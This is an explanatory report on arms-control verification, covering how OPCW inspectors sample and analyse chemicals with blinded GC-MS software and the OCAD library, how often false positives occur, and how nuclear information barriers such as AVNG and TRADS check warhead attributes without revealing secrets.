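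When a team plans to take samples, the host usually does its point-of-entry check of the equipment at the plant. In 12 of the 13 trial inspections, the equipment went directly to the site, so the team did not have to unpack and repack it at an airport. The UK government also checks equipment at the plant, where a technical adviser from its defence laboratory at Porton Down goes through it with one of the inspectors and compares it with the inspection mandate and the approved list.

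Once the instrument is running, it may stay on overnight. In 2009 the OPCW introduced an automatic injector, which feeds in prepared samples while the chemist does other work. The GC-MS is often in a laboratory that other people are using, so the OPCW developed a method of sealing it when it is idle or unattended. British firms must also give the team a lockable room, which the inspectors lock and seal whenever they leave it empty.

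The seals protect the inspectors, who need to know that nobody has altered the software or interfered with the results. They also protect the firm's data from third parties. This is especially important when the laboratory is off-site, as it was in three of the trial inspections because the plants were too small to provide laboratory space. The inspectors' chemists worked at another location within two hours' drive.

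Some member states were also concerned that the GC-MS computer came with two commercial libraries on its hard disk, which could be used to identify a firm's other chemicals from the data. The OPCW removed the libraries from the standard disk, and a team can install them only in open mode and with the host's agreement. This makes casual or accidental searching much harder, but it does not protect data that have left the site, because anyone with the raw file could search it against a commercial library elsewhere.

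The rules for the end of the inspection are therefore the most important ones, and hosts have several ways to apply them:

- The host can keep the removable hard disk. Mogl gave this as the reason for running the instrument from such a disk.
- The host and the Secretariat can leave the data at the site in joint custody, as the equipment list provides.
- The team can erase its disks. British officials check that it has erased all its computers' hard drives, and that it takes no information or documents away without the firm's full consent.

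Erasing the data protects the firm most, if the erasure is thorough. But if another state later questions the result, nobody can go back to the original run, and a laboratory would have to analyze a stored portion of the sample. Joint custody preserves the evidence, but it also keeps an inventory of the firm's chemicals in storage for as long as the arrangement lasts.

Leftover chemicals can reveal as much as the data on the disk. An American firm can ask for all unused sample back, and waste from the analysis normally stays on site. The instrument may also hold residues in its injector or column, so the requirement for removable parts applies to glassware as well as electronics.

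### The "new blinded" mode

When a match is doubtful, blinded mode hides evidence that could clear the firm, such as a better match in a larger library. In such cases, the team originally had to reinstall the computer's hard drive and analyze the sample again, which took a long time.

In August 2008 the US government asked the Secretariat whether inspectors could use a larger library than OCAD without leaving blinded mode. *Cablegate* (2008), a US diplomatic cable on the New Zealand news site Scoop, records the reply. Only open mode gave access to a commercial library at the time, but the Secretariat was developing a "new blinded" mode that would also give access to one, and expected to have it ready the following year.

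The OPCW's 2009 notice describes the new mode as one in which the team could, if the host agreed, consult a commercial library about compounds that had already matched OCAD. All the security features of the original blinded mode would remain. In the invented sample of 40 compounds, the chemist could look up the two matches and find that one was an innocent by-product, while the other 38 would stay hidden.

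The firm would still disclose some information, because the commercial library would name the by-product. A stricter design could report only that some unscheduled compound fits the spectrum better. The OPCW's notice refers to "rapid identification", which suggests that inspectors would see the name.

The new mode can show that an apparent scheduled chemical is something else, but it does not help identify a scheduled chemical that OCAD lacks, because such a compound produces no match for the chemist to look up.

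It is less clear whether inspectors ever used the new version. In July 2009 the OPCW announced that it would be available for future Schedule 2 inspections, but the 2010 equipment list still refers to "dual-mode" software. According to an OPCW leaflet from 2014 or later, chemists can use commercial libraries unless the instrument is in "restricted" mode, which limits what they can find out about a sample. That is the original blinded mode. The OPCW evidently finished developing the new version, or came close, but none of these documents mentions an inspection in which a team used it.

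### Instruments and laboratories on the host's side

A host that distrusts the OPCW's instrument can offer its own. The treaty allows the host to carry out the analysis on site while inspectors watch. In the United States, the firm, the government's escorts and the inspectors must all agree to this, and the firm may have to configure its equipment to meet the inspectors' criteria.

If the firm asks for help, a government team sets up the firm's GC-MS before the inspection, using settings that the inspectors have approved. The team can also install AMDIS and OCAD and try them on a current sample or on earlier results. The firm then learns privately whether anything in its normal production triggers a match. During the inspection, AMDIS limits what the inspectors see, and the raw data never leave the firm's computer.

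This arrangement shifts the problem of trust from the plant to the inspectors. Mogl warned that inspectors may find it rather difficult to verify that the plant's software works properly, or that its laboratory chemicals are what the operator says they are. The difficulty is greatest in a search for undeclared chemicals, because a dishonest host would only have to make the instrument miss one compound. Mogl argued that such a search is credible only if the analysis follows the OPCW's procedures, meets its quality criteria and uses OCAD.

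In 2005 the OPCW routinely relied on hosts' own procedures only at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Inspectors there mostly need to confirm the identity of an agent the host has already declared, and a host has little reason to fake the presence of an agent it admits to having.

An American firm may provide the solvents and reagents for the inspectors' own analysis, but only in sealed, unopened containers. The producer must have certified the purity of the solvents and reagents, which must be at least six months from expiry. These rules make it harder to introduce a solvent that would destroy or mask a chemical of interest.

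The US government also has a contract with the Army's Chemical and Biological Forensic Analytical Center at Edgewood, Maryland, which can send a mobile laboratory with equipment similar to the OPCW's. The laboratory is a fallback for when the inspectors have no instrument and the plant cannot do the analysis, or when someone needs to confirm a result. The Commerce Department warns that sending for it may prolong the inspection.

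If a result is ambiguous and the host agrees, outside laboratories test the samples. These laboratories can identify far more than scheduled chemicals, and no blinding software limits what their chemists see. The OPCW codes each sample so that the laboratory does not know where it came from, and the laboratory may report only what is relevant to the OPCW's question. The firm's protection then depends mainly on the discretion of the laboratory staff.

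Section 304(f)(1) of the US law implementing the Convention partly blocks this route by banning the sending of samples abroad. In 2006 the two designated laboratories in the United States were the Army center at Edgewood and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. These two just met the treaty's minimum, but both were government laboratories. When inspectors could not settle a case at the plant, other states would have had to accept the findings of the inspected state's own institutions. If the Army's mobile laboratory had already tested the sample, one of the two later opinions would have come from the same center, Edgewood.

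### Handheld Raman instruments

Inspectors also use a simpler instrument, the handheld Raman spectrometer, which can identify a firm's other chemicals. It shines a laser at a substance and measures how the wavelength of the scattered light changes. The resulting pattern depends on the substance's molecules, and software compares it with a library of known patterns. The OPCW used Raman instruments in Syria and at the British military port of Marchwood, where it checked the chemicals left over after the ship *Cape Ray* neutralised chemical weapons.

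Inspectors also use the method at Schedule 1 sites. An inspection team leader described this work to the Validation Group, the experts who review data for OCAD, and the group discussed adding Raman spectra to the database (OPCW, 2018). Without such spectra in OCAD, the instrument has to use a library from another source. If that library is a general-purpose one, the instrument will identify a firm's solvent or product as readily as a nerve agent.

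The rule on suppressing unrelated information covers all analytical equipment, so a Raman instrument needs a library adjusted to leave out unscheduled chemicals. As with the GC-MS, this limits only which chemicals the software can name. The instrument still measures the whole spectrum, so the host has to make sure that the screen does not display the spectrum and that the instrument's memory stays on site.

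Raman is also less useful in a search for undeclared chemicals. In 2000 the OPCW chose to concentrate on GC-MS instead of infrared spectroscopy, a related optical method, because infrared could not show that undeclared scheduled chemicals were absent. Raman has the same difficulty with traces in a mixture, because it does not separate the components before measuring them. It is better suited to confirming that a container holds the chemical the host has declared.

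## Missed chemicals and false matches in inspections

A blinded instrument can identify only the chemicals in its library, OCAD, so it will miss any scheduled chemical that OCAD lacks. It may also report a scheduled chemical that is not in the sample if a harmless chemical closely resembles an entry. Inspectors have dealt with false matches on many visits, but nobody can count misses in the same way because undetected chemicals do not appear in inspection reports.

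### How a chemical gets into the library

Laboratories measure reference chemicals and send their data to the OPCW, where a Validation Group of specialists reviews them. Most of the data come from the OPCW's designated laboratories.

The OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2023) requires at least three evaluators with experience of the technique to examine each submission. Each evaluator can accept it, ask for minor or major corrections, postpone a decision or reject it. They must then discuss their differences and reach a consensus. The group passes the approved data to the Director-General, who proposes them for approval to the Executive Council, a political body of 41 member states. Any member state can raise concerns before the Council meets.

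The technical rules are meant to make spectra from different laboratories comparable. A spectrum must start at m/z 40 or lower and continue to at least 50 units above the compound's molecular weight. The OPCW rejects spectra from ion traps, a type of spectrometer that can produce different fragment patterns from the standard instruments. It recommends that laboratories extract their spectra with AMDIS, the same software inspectors will use to extract the spectra they compare with them.

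A laboratory that can measure a retention index must submit it with the mass spectrum. For older entries that have no index, it may submit a predicted value. It must then explain the method, estimate the uncertainty and make the same calculation for at least three similar chemicals whose indices are already in OCAD.

The laboratory need not state the purity or source of its sample, so the evaluators may have little except the data to show whether the laboratory measured the right substance. The OPCW (2025) reported that the Validation Group had found duplicate entries in OCAD, as well as entries with incorrect names and structures, and had recommended removing them. The OPCW can delete a poor entry if OCAD has others for the same chemical. If there are no others, the procedures call for a new measurement as a priority.

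A wrong library entry can produce a convincing match. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* (Koester, Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a proficiency test taken by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Designated laboratories must pass such tests to keep their status. An unknown compound in one sample scored 947 out of 999 against an entry in NIST's general library, and the software gave the identification an 85% probability of being correct.

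The team made the compound listed in the library entry and ran it through the same instrument. It left the column at a different time from the unknown and had a different spectrum, so the library entry was wrong. The unknown was an isomer of the listed compound, which the team confirmed by making the isomer and comparing it with the sample by several techniques. If the laboratory had reported the listed compound, it would have failed the test and lost its designation.

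An inspection team has one main technique, at most 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site, and no practical way to make a reference chemical there. In blinded mode, it also cannot browse the data for signs that an entry is wrong. Inspectors therefore depend heavily on the Validation Group to have caught errors beforehand. The OPCW does not validate entries in commercial libraries, so inspectors lack this protection when they use one to settle a doubtful match.

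### What a closed list leaves out

The OPCW's draft annual report for 2017 gives the number of chemicals for which OCAD held each type of data. The last column of the table is the number with a mass spectrum minus the number with a retention index, so at least that many chemicals had a mass spectrum but no retention index.

| Start of year | Chemicals with a mass spectrum | Chemicals with a retention index | Difference |
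|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,731 | 3,560 | 171 |
| 2014 | 3,898 | 3,740 | 158 |
| 2015 | 4,003 | 3,866 | 137 |
| 2016 | 4,022 | 3,878 | 144 |
| 2017 | 4,225 | 4,089 | 136 |
| 2018 | 4,566 | 4,439 | 127 |

The library grew by 22% in five years, and the share of entries that inspectors could check by retention index rose slightly. *Chemical Analysis in Verification* (Forman and Gregg, 2014), a presentation by two OPCW officials, gives a higher total of more than 5,000 scheduled chemicals in July 2014. That figure does not match the official table and may be a count of data entries instead of chemicals.

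The OPCW (2026) released version 28 of its database in January 2026. The full database now covers six techniques, including two newer forms of mass spectrometry. The on-site version contains only ordinary mass spectra and retention indices, and a selection program lets inspectors load part of it for a particular inspection.

Even several thousand entries cannot cover everything in the schedules. According to Koester and colleagues, the family that includes sarin has hundreds of members. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the Convention, gives the number of different scheduled chemicals that member states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023 as 2,236. OCAD has far more entries, but some are for derivatives that form when chemists prepare a sample, so its size does not show that it includes every declared chemical.

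At one plant inspected in the OPCW's trial, the OPCW Central Analytical Database (OCAD), the library used to identify chemicals in samples, had no data for three of the four Schedule 2 chemicals that the plant had declared. This did little harm there, because the inspectors already knew that the chemicals were present. But sampling is meant to find scheduled chemicals that a plant has not declared, and the library could not have identified any of these three at a plant that had left them out of its declaration. The three were also commercial products, not obscure members of a chemical family that no one had ever made. The OPCW concluded that it should fill such gaps, particularly for scheduled chemicals that firms handle commercially.

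*Sampling and Analysis*, an OPCW leaflet written after the trial, in about 2014, still lists as a limitation of the method that a plant's scheduled chemical may be missing from OCAD.

New entries also take time to reach inspectors. The Validation Group considered some of the data for version 28 in September 2024, the Executive Council approved them in July 2025, and the OPCW released them in January 2026, 16 months after the group met. The schedules can change in the meantime. Member states added chemicals to them in November 2019, and version 28 includes data on some of these. The Validation Group held its sixty-second meeting in September 2026, according to *OPCW institutional documents*, the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of the organisation's papers.

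A clean result therefore means only that the instrument detected no match with the library it was using that day. It does not show that all scheduled chemicals were absent, which is what inspectors are meant to check under the treaty.

### The dispute over unscheduled chemicals

The OPCW could make the library more useful by adding chemicals that are not in the schedules. Some are toxic enough to be used as weapons, and the treaty's general ban applies to them even though they are unlisted. Others are ingredients or breakdown products of listed agents, so they may be evidence that someone has made or stored an agent that is no longer present. Adding harmless chemicals that resemble scheduled ones would also help the software avoid false alarms, because it can then find the better match.

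The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board recommended adding both potential weapons and chemicals that inspectors might confuse with scheduled ones. According to Forman and Gregg, the Director-General agreed in January 2013 that the Secretariat needed data on relevant unscheduled chemicals.

A firm can accept a blinded instrument because it reports only chemicals that concern the OPCW. The objection is that each unscheduled chemical in the library is one more substance the instrument could reveal, and an ingredient of a weapon may also be an ordinary industrial product. The treaty's wording supports the objection, since it authorises sampling at industrial plants to look for undeclared *scheduled* chemicals. A match with an unscheduled chemical might raise suspicion even though the firm had no duty to declare it.

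Member states compromised in October 2017. The Executive Council approved data on unscheduled chemicals, but inspectors may use the data during an inspection only if the inspected state agrees. The 2018 release was the first to include unscheduled chemicals other than derivatives.

The Council approved another set in July 2025. The OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025) records that no member state had raised concerns beforehand, and repeats the requirement for consent. States apparently no longer object much to including these chemicals in the database, as long as they control its use on their own territory.

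The compromise protects firms, but it makes the extra data least reliable as a safeguard against a dishonest host, who can refuse its use. Inspectors can infer little from a refusal, because an honest firm may also refuse for commercial reasons. Refusal does not affect the search for scheduled chemicals. An honest host may benefit from agreeing, because the additional entries can help to clear it.

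When the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack, its analysis covers any relevant chemical, including those not in OCAD, according to its leaflet. Investigators are trying to find out what harmed people, and a restricted list could exclude the chemical responsible.

### False positives and real impurities

An unexpected match at a compliant plant may be either a false positive, in which an unscheduled chemical is misidentified as a scheduled one, or a correct match to a scheduled chemical present as an impurity in an amount too small for the firm to have to declare. The OPCW's *Progress Report on the Use of Sampling and Analysis* (2016) describes both as routine.

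False positives arise because related molecules often break into the same fragments. A spectrum may clearly show that a molecule contains a particular chemical group without showing the rest of its structure.

Mallard tried to measure this risk by comparing OPCW spectra with NIST's general library. No one could measure it properly until the OPCW had settled on an official database, an instrument and software. Confusions with Schedule 1 chemicals were the most numerous and the most serious. Retention indices would have removed most of them, though perhaps not all those in the family that includes VX.

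The result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing one library with another. Library spectra are clean, whereas a plant sample may contain overlapping compounds that distort each other's spectra. NIST's library also cannot include every industrial by-product, and some of the missing ones could resemble a scheduled chemical in both spectrum and retention time. Mallard called the evaluation preliminary. It supports using retention indices more strongly than it supports any particular estimate of how many false positives inspectors should expect.

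A retention index cannot remove a match with a real impurity, because the identification is correct. Inspectors then need to know how much of the chemical is present and why. A trace may be an unavoidable by-product, while a large amount would suggest that the plant was making it. The inspectors could not measure quantities during the trial. The OPCW said afterwards that even an approximate measurement would help confirm that a chemical was only a low-level impurity, and its laboratory began to develop a method.

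The distinction can matter even for warfare agents. The Scientific Advisory Board judged that small amounts of sulfur mustard or nitrogen mustard could form as impurities in industrial production. In May 2015 the Secretariat issued an interim procedure for handling such cases. Without that procedure, correctly identifying a Schedule 1 chemical at a lawful plant could have caused a diplomatic incident.

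The OPCW's leaflet calls impurities and false positives the biggest challenge in sampling because they "undermine the credibility of the results". Once a host has cleared up several false alarms, both the host and the inspectors may take the next match less seriously.

### The inspection record

The trial ended in March 2008 after 13 inspections, 11 in open mode and two in blinded mode. All finished within the 96-hour limit. The OPCW concluded that none of the plants was producing, processing or consuming undeclared scheduled chemicals. One team had to replace a dead laptop battery and a mass spectrometer filament, and later teams took more spare parts.

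Sampling typically increased a team from three people to five, because two analytical chemists worked while the others inspected the plant. It added about €15,000 to the cost of each inspection, for shipping the equipment and for the chemists' travel and allowances. At that rate, the whole trial cost about €195,000 more than the same inspections would have cost without sampling.

The Secretariat planned to gradually increase the number of sampling inspections at Schedule 2 sites, with eight to ten in 2008 and up to 12 in 2009, but the number barely rose. According to the OPCW's draft report for 2017, its inspectors took samples on eight to eleven industry inspections each year from 2007 to 2017. The two in 2006 brought the total to 104, of which 98 were at Schedule 2 sites. By then, all 20 states with Schedule 2 sites open to inspection had hosted at least one sampling inspection.

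The 2016 progress report gives the most detail. By February of that year, the Secretariat had carried out 82 sampling inspections at Schedule 2 sites. Only one team had been unable to complete the sampling as instructed, because of an equipment fault it could not repair on site. Inspectors routinely found matches with scheduled chemicals that the plant had not declared, but they attributed every match to low-level impurities or false positives.

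Seventy-eight percent of the plants made their products in batches with multipurpose equipment, the flexible kind that worried the OPCW most. Another 18% used dedicated equipment in batches, and only 4% ran continuously.

The Secretariat followed risk less closely when choosing countries. In 2008 it had rejected geographical quotas as contrary to the treaty's risk-based approach, but by 2016 it was limiting each state to one sampling inspection at a Schedule 2 site per calendar year. Five states had 67% of the sites, so a plant there was less likely to face sampling than a similar plant elsewhere. Asia had 49% of the sites and 37% of the sampling inspections, while the group of Western European and other states had 50% of the sites and 60% of the inspections. The limit spread the burden fairly among governments, but it also meant that a state with dozens of plants knew at most one of them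 would have to provide a sample in any year.

The Secretariat has also extended sampling to other types of plant, where an inspection normally lasts only 24 hours. In 2015 it tested the method at one Schedule 3 site and one other chemical plant, both in states that had agreed beforehand and helped prepare. In February 2016 it sampled at another plant, which it had chosen itself and whose government knew little about the procedure in advance, and again finished in time. It warned that more complicated cases might require some flexibility from the host.

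In 2016 the Secretariat considered eight to 12 sampling inspections a year a reasonable balance between the treaty's requirements and its resources. It then carried out 42 Schedule 2 inspections a year, so it sampled at about one in five. The OPCW (2025) counted 200 industry inspections in 2024, again including 42 at Schedule 2 sites. If the Secretariat has kept to its earlier range, most Schedule 2 inspections still involve no sampling.

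This record gives a fair idea of how often the method raises false alarms, but almost no idea of how often it misses something. To measure misses, inspectors would need to know from a source other than the test what was in the reactors. The absence of any confirmed violation may mean that the operators of declared plants are honest, that the prospect of sampling deters cheating, or that the method has failed to detect violations.

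### Eighteen inspections in detail

The best figures on false positives come from an unclassified US diplomatic cable of October 2008, which WikiLeaks published and Scoop reposted. The cable includes the Secretariat's written answers to US government questions. By then, the OPCW had completed 18 sampling inspections at Schedule 2 sites.

| Result | Inspections |
|---|---|
| No match with OCAD | 7 |
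| An undeclared scheduled chemical | 1 |
| False positives, settled by retention index or analysis of the spectrum | 8 |
| False positives, settled with a commercial library | 2 |
| Total | 18 |

At least one false positive occurred in 56% of the inspections. Because there were so few inspections, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 31% to 78%. Even at about 31%, false positives would be a normal part of the work.

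The figure can be consistent with Stein's tests, in which none of the five best-known agents produced a false match at the usual threshold in 43,006 files, because an inspection compares every compound in the sample with thousands of library entries. If a library had 4,000 entries and each had an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of producing a false match during an inspection, about 55% of inspections would have at least one false match. The OPCW also favoured plants that were likely to contain relatives of scheduled chemicals.

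The software used at the time probably raised the count too. Until the OPCW updated it in 2009, a chemist might see a match with the wrong retention index and rule it out, but the inspection would still count as one with a false positive. With the later software, some of the eight cases would not have been counted, even though the chemistry and the accuracy of the measurement would have been the same.

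In the two remaining cases, the team consulted a commercial library with the host's agreement. If those hosts had insisted on blinded mode throughout, the matches would have stayed unresolved. Some of the other eight may also have depended on open mode. We can't tell from the Secretariat's answer, which doesn't separate the cases that needed only a retention index from those in which a chemist examined the spectrum.

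The single finding of an undeclared scheduled chemical was probably less serious than it sounds. The Secretariat did not identify the chemical, the amount or the plant, but it told the US government that the team and the host had been able to explain every result that differed from expectations. A plant may lawfully contain an undeclared scheduled chemical in amounts below the declaration threshold. One of the ten inspections with false positives also found scheduled chemicals at low levels.

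Published OPCW documents broadly support the cable's account. The report on the trial mentions impurities that matched OCAD on "a number of inspections", the 2009 notice was partly about reducing false positives, and the 2016 report calls unexpected matches routine. However, none of them gives the cable's exact counts or uses the same categories. The trial report emphasises impurities that the inspectors had expected, whereas the cable classifies nearly all the matches as false positives. The Secretariat may have used that term in 2008 for any match that had an innocent explanation, in which case the instrument identified chemicals correctly more often than the table suggests.

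### Whether sampling should be routine

The US government had asked its questions because it was unhappy about a November 2007 inspection on US territory. The inspection team successfully took and analyzed a sample, but the American officials accompanying it questioned its reasons for sampling and the scope of the analysis.

The cable describes sampling as "intrusive, yet potentially valuable". In the American view, inspectors could not justify a request for samples merely by citing paragraph 27, which makes sampling compulsory at Schedule 2 sites. They should link the request to the inspection mandate and to risks at the site, and should first consider whether a less intrusive method would do. The US government also held that inspectors did not have to use sampling equipment just because they had brought it. It relied on paragraph 20 of the same part of the Verification Annex, which requires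 the Secretariat to take account of the chemical, the plant and its activities when deciding how intensive inspections should be. It added that the American chemical industry wanted the Secretariat to use sampling in a measured way.

The Secretariat replied that paragraph 27 was sufficient grounds. Under the treaty, sampling "shall be undertaken", no special conditions apply to it, and the Secretariat has no freedom to choose among its methods. Inspectors do not have to justify checking records or walking round the plant, and the Secretariat regarded sampling as the same kind of routine tool.

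The Secretariat had the better case on the wording, since the rules for other plants use "may", which suggests that the negotiators chose "shall" deliberately. Its practice was harder to defend, because it told the US government that the treaty obliged it to sample during *all* Schedule 2 inspections but was doing so at about one in five. It was already deciding where sampling was worthwhile, and the US government could reasonably ask how it made those decisions.

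But under the American proposal, every request for a sample would have implied some suspicion of the firm, because inspectors could have sampled only when they could give a reason specific to the site. Routine sampling avoids this, just as a random tax audit does not imply fraud. The proposal would also have made sampling least likely at plants whose records looked convincing, even though the Secretariat values sampling because records alone cannot give absolute assurance.

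The Secretariat's later practice partly satisfied each side. According to the 2016 report, the Secretariat selected sites using the criteria in paragraph 20, which are the risk from the chemical, the characteristics of the plant and the nature of its activities. It still cited paragraph 27 as the basis for sampling. Risk therefore determined which plants faced sampling, but inspectors could ask for a sample without suspecting the plant of anything.

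### Why most early hosts chose open mode

The Secretariat took the 11 inspections in open mode as a sign that most hosts no longer feared for their confidential information. That is possible, but hosts also had a practical reason to choose open mode. A false positive was more likely than not, and open mode was the quickest way to clear it up. In blinded mode, an apparent scheduled chemical might have stayed on the record until the team switched modes and repeated the analysis. Some hosts may have worried more about a false accusation than about a chemist seeing their by-products.

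They also had other protections, such as the right to keep the hard disk, and many had already seen the instrument demonstrated at the OPCW Laboratory.

The sample was also small and unusual. Each of the 13 countries was hosting its first such inspection, at a plant the OPCW had already visited at least once, and the OPCW praised their cooperation as excellent. These governments may have wanted the trial to succeed. The choice of mode also formally belonged to the state, although it was the firm that risked losing its secrets, and the figures do not show how many firms would have made the same choice.

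Two of the 13 hosts insisted on blinded mode, and according to the leaflet from about 2014, some companies still required it several years later. The option of blinded mode may also have influenced hosts that never used it. A government that can switch to it for a sensitive plant has less reason to oppose sampling altogether and can be more open at its other plants.

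## Nuclear barriers that measure attributes or compare templates

When a GC-MS reports a doubtful match, a chemical firm can agree to open mode and let the inspectors see the rest of the data. A state that presents a nuclear warhead for inspection can't do this. The gamma rays and neutrons a warhead emits depend on its contents and the arrangement of its parts. MacArthur, in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, concludes that any useful radiation measurement of a classified object is itself classified.

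The host isn't free to waive that secrecy either. Under Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons must not help other states acquire them. Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that this duty logically extends to what international inspectors may learn.

Whether a gamma spectrum is secret depends partly on its context. American emergency workers who find a suspicious device can send its spectrum over the internet for analysis. According to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020), the US government does not always classify such a spectrum if nobody has linked it to a particular weapon design. But an arms inspection makes that link, because the host has to declare what the object is.

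Treaties have so far avoided the problem by counting the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry warheads, so American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads themselves only indirectly (Yan and Glaser, 2015, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*). According to Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, this left shorter-range, "nonstrategic" warheads outside formal verification. A treaty that limited the total number of warheads would need a way to check each one.

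Weapons laboratories have developed two methods. An attribute system checks whether an item has agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A template system checks whether the item's radiation matches that of a reference item.

### How an attribute system works

The Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built an attribute system called AVNG at Sarov, under a contract with American laboratories. The system tests whether a sealed container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than 2 kg of it. The operator puts the container inside a neutron counter with a germanium gamma-ray detector beside it and closes the door.

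The software tests for plutonium by checking the gamma spectrum for peaks. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at fixed energies, which a germanium detector measures precisely enough to show as narrow, separate peaks.

The plutonium's grade depends on the ratio of two isotopes: plutonium-239, which weapon designers want, and plutonium-240, which reactors also produce. According to Shea, weapons plutonium in both Russia and the United States contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, so the agreed test is a 240-to-239 ratio below 0.1. The software can compare two gamma-ray peaks near 640 keV (thousand electronvolts, a unit of energy), one from each isotope, and then correct for how often each isotope emits its gamma ray. The peaks are less than 4 keV apart, so the system needs a germanium detector to separate them.

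Mass is harder to measure because plutonium absorbs most of the gamma rays from its own interior, but neutrons escape more easily. Plutonium-240 atoms occasionally split on their own, and each split releases several neutrons at almost the same moment, whereas other processes release them one at a time. The counter records how often neutrons arrive singly, in pairs and in threes. The software uses these rates to estimate the mass of plutonium-240, then uses the isotopic ratio to calculate the total plutonium mass.

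In a hypothetical case, the neutron data indicate 120 g of plutonium-240 and the gamma data give a plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 ratio of 0.06. The item therefore contains 120 / 0.06 = 2,000 g of plutonium-239, or about 2.12 kg of plutonium in total, ignoring minor isotopes. It passes all three tests, and the inspector sees three green lights, just as they would for an item with 5 kg of the same plutonium.

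*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) specifies a system that reveals only yes-or-no results. Its computers have no hard drives and hold measurements only in memory that loses its contents when the power fails. The two detectors should run at the same time, so that neither result has to be stored until the other is ready. Operators control the system with a few switches, and the results leave through a one-way connection. If anyone opens the enclosure during a classified measurement, a separate security circuit cuts the power.

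AVNG has an open mode, used only for test items that contain no secrets. Inspectors can use it to check the machine beforehand, but not to settle a doubt about a warhead.

### The Trilateral Initiative

The attributes came from the Trilateral Initiative, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on a way to place weapons material under permanent IAEA monitoring. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, describes four levels of ambition that the parties considered:

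1. Accept only unclassified material.
2. Accept classified material without trying to establish that it came from a warhead.
3. Verify that each item is a warhead or a specified component, including the model.
4. Follow warheads from the moment they leave their missiles or aircraft.

The participants chose the second level because the IAEA could already monitor unclassified material, and the third level would have required templates, which raised far greater security concerns and would have had to be proven genuine. They had also looked for a measurement that could not collect secret information at all, but found none that was suitable.

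An attribute test was enough because it was only one step in a longer process. After the test, sealed containers would go to a plant that converted the plutonium into an unclassified form. The IAEA would monitor everything that entered and left the plant and measure the output by its normal methods. To decide how many containers to check, the group assumed that a state could gain a strategic advantage by taking back about 1% of the monitored stock.

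American laboratories built a prototype in 1999, but nobody certified it for use on secret objects or authenticated it. In August 2000 a different American programme showed another system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos. White (2012) reports in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems* that this system tested six attributes in about an hour. They were the original three plus the plutonium's age, the absence of plutonium oxide and the symmetry of the object. The system used a mass threshold of 500 g.

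This system measured a real component of an American nuclear weapon with the Russians present. It showed that a host could certify a barrier for use on a secret object in front of foreign visitors. But according to Glaser and colleagues, the visitors had no way to authenticate the barrier.

Secrecy also made faults in the prototypes harder to diagnose. Langner and colleagues report that intermittent faults occurred in secure mode but not in open mode, and that engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode showed no diagnostic information. They suggested a display of error codes that only the host could read. This would help with repairs but would also give the host information during an inspection that the inspector could not see.

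By November 2001 the two governments were close to a model agreement. Shea blames the initiative's end on the less supportive new Bush and Putin administrations and on a separate plutonium agreement that had diverted political attention. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and ended it. Their final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out the verification. That was somewhat generous, since Shea listed authentication among the unresolved issues at a later seminar, which is described in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*.

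### The test at Sarov

Work on AVNG continued after the initiative ended, and VNIIEF demonstrated the finished system in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed events by telephone and watched a video of each morning's work that afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments and gave them unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to show on camera.

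Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, describe tests with three plutonium sources:

| Test source | Contains plutonium | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |

The operators also tried an "imitator" that emitted neutrons from californium and gamma rays from europium. The correct lights came on in every measurement. The system shut down properly when the operators opened a door, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power.

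These were fairly easy cases. VNIIEF had made a fourth source, of 2 kg with a ratio of 0.10, on both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it. Nearly all the measurements were in open mode. To test secure mode with plutonium, the operators filled in a groove on the container that marked it as unclassified and remeasured the 1 kg source with the 0.25 ratio. This was a good way to check that both modes gave the same answer, but they did it with only one item.

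### TRADS and the UK–Norway barrier

AVNG filled a shielded room, but in 1999 Sandia National Laboratories, another American weapons laboratory, built a portable, battery-powered system called TRADS, the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System. Sandia intended it for complete weapons as well as components, and tested it that year at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, reports that TRADS could confirm the mass and isotopic attributes with high confidence using a single germanium detector.

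Without a neutron counter, TRADS could estimate only a minimum mass. Seager warned that the threshold might have to be considerably lower than the item's actual mass. A lower threshold would stop genuine items from failing, but would also let a cheat pass with less plutonium.

The United Kingdom and Norway began developing a barrier together in 2007, the first such project to pair a state that has nuclear weapons with one that does not. Their device checks whether plutonium is present and whether the proportion of plutonium-239 is high enough, but it does not measure mass. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the team tested the device in 2012 on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and tested the new version on internationally recognised standards in 2014.

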